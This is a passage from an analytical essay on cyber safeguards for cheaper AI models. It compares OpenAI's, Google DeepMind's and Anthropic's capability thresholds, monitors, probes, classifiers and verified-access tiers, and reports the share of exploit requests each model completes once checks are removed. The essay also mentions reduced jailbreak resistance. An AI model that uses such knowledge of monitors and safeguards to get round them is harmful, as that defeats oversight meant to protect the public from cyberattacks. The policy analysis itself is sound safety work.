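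The same card rates Astra High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, and rates Sol below that level. OpenAI therefore judged Sol equal to Astra in one field and weaker in another, much as Anthropic did with Sonnet 5.5 in cyber and biology. OpenAI's decision is the closest parallel at another company to the Sonnet 5.5 decision, and it goes further because OpenAI put the cheaper model at its highest formal level.

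OpenAI also found that the two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some tests, and responded by adjusting what the models refuse. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly fixed. A high classification leads to stronger safeguards, but does not guarantee that they will work as well as the previous model's.

The level does not determine who may use a model either. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities, is also Critical, but OpenAI initially limits it to selected customers in Daybreak Red, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Daybreak Red is the less restricted tier of OpenAI's verified access programme, and the other tier, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work.

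OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model based on it, suggest that refusal training does much of the blocking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives the share of sensitive requests, such as building chains of exploits or gaining higher privileges, that each version completed:

| Model and access | Sensitive requests completed |
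|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Daybreak Blue removes the system-level checks that screen cyber requests, but the completion rate rose by only half a percentage point because the model, Sol, still refused nearly everything. In Anthropic's access test on Opus 5.5, by contrast, loosening the safeguards was enough for the same model to complete most of its runs. An OpenAI customer who needs to do offensive cyber work therefore needs a different model and approval to use it.

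### Google's and Anthropic's thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defines its cyber threshold by capability. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold when it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm. Google also uses a lower alert threshold to identify models that may be getting close to the full one. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold but not reached the full one.

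This definition does not exempt Flash, Google's cheaper and faster line of models. The definition is close to the idea of uplift because it concerns the harm a model adds. It is hard to test directly because expected harm depends on who the attackers are and what other tools they have.

Anthropic takes a less formal approach to cyber. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but had no threshold that would trigger predetermined protections. Anthropic's cyber safeguards, including those on Sonnet 5.5, therefore seem to operate largely outside the policy's thresholds.

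This lets Anthropic make small adjustments from model to model, but outsiders have no published standard for judging those adjustments. OpenAI's definitions provide one, although people can disagree about what counts as a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's levels are also broad enough that the High level includes both Luna and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI still has to use judgement to set safeguards within that level.

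The table compares models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A dash means that the sources cited here do not give the information.

| Model | Formal cyber level | Automated cyber checks | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Probes and two-stage monitor | Block; user can retry on a weaker model |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | High | Probes and two-stage monitor | Block; retry option – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | High | Two-stage monitor without probes | Block; retry option – |
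| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | OpenAI's strongest to date; details – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | OpenAI's strongest to date; details – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None given | Classifiers; use of probes – | Automatic switch to Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's apps |

Two of the largest developers have extended cyber safeguards to cheaper models because of what those models can do. Google's definition would support the same practice. The companies agree less on how to decide which safeguards a given capability requires.

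### How long the safeguards can matter

All of these protections apply to models that the developer runs on its own computers, not to open-weight models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Safeguards on a mid-tier model are useful for less time than this lag, because the lag starts when a frontier model first reaches a given level of skill, and a mid-tier model reaches that level later. If open-weight models trail the frontier by L months and the mid-tier model trails it by D months, an open-weight equivalent appears L − D months after the mid-tier model.

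Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 on multi-stage attacks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9 and Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, so D, the gap between the two releases, is about 3.6 months. If open-weight models lag Mythos 5 by four to seven months, they would reach this level between October 9, 2026 and January 9, 2027. The safeguards on Sonnet 5.5 would then be in place for between 11 days and about three and a half months before an open-weight model could replace Sonnet 5.5.

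These dates are rough. The lag may change as both kinds of model improve, and may differ between carrying out a long attack and writing a browser exploit. An open-weight model that matches Sonnet 5.5 on a test could also cost more to run or be harder to set up. The calculation still shows that a developer gets more time from mid-tier safeguards if its cheaper models catch up with its flagships quickly.

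### Are a few months worth having?

One reading of the lag is that safeguards on mid-tier models achieve little, because they inconvenience defenders from the day of release while attackers need only wait for the next good open-weight model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, says that some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, since attackers use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

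Strict blocking may also make some attackers harder to monitor by pushing them to open-weight models sooner. A developer can watch for misuse on its own service, close accounts and warn victims, as Anthropic did with the operations in its threat reports. It can do none of this when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

The other reading is that defenders can do a lot in a few months. In July, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. It saw this as an opportunity to repair systems first, but warned that it could shrink as models got better at attacking.

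OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to develop exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Help Net Security reported. According to the Vanguard USA, TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. Reports differ on how many of the flaws have been fixed. Help Net Security says Mozilla has released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, while the Vanguard USA cites CyberScoop as saying all the reported vulnerabilities have patches.

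GPT-6 Cyber was announced on November 5. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they would match it between March and June 2027. By then, anyone who keeps Firefox and Linux up to date should have most of these repairs.

Many people do not keep their systems up to date, and how much the delay helps depends on how quickly owners install fixes. Suppose they fix 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After four months 41% would still be vulnerable, and after seven months 21%. At 5% a month, which might be closer to the rate for neglected routers or industrial equipment, 81% would still be vulnerable after four months and 70% after seven.

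Publishing a fix can make systems that have not installed it less safe, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. A capable open-weight model could work from the patch, as models do in ExploitBench, and attack anyone who has not updated.

Defenders also need good models during the months of delay that the safeguards provide. If the classifiers stop most defenders from looking for flaws, the delay protects them from attackers, but they can do less with the time. The second reading is therefore a much stronger argument for strict limits on writing exploits than for limits on finding and repairing flaws. It also makes fast approval for verified access more important, since a wait of several weeks would use up much of the delay.

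Defenders also gain these months again with each generation of models. Any one skill becomes available without safeguards fairly soon, but by then developers have usually released a stronger model with safeguards. As long as open-weight models remain behind and the safeguards hold, attackers without another source would always be working with skills that defenders got several months earlier. This continuing head start is worth more than the protection on any single model. An unprotected cheaper model can weaken it by giving attackers the newer skills as soon as the model is released.
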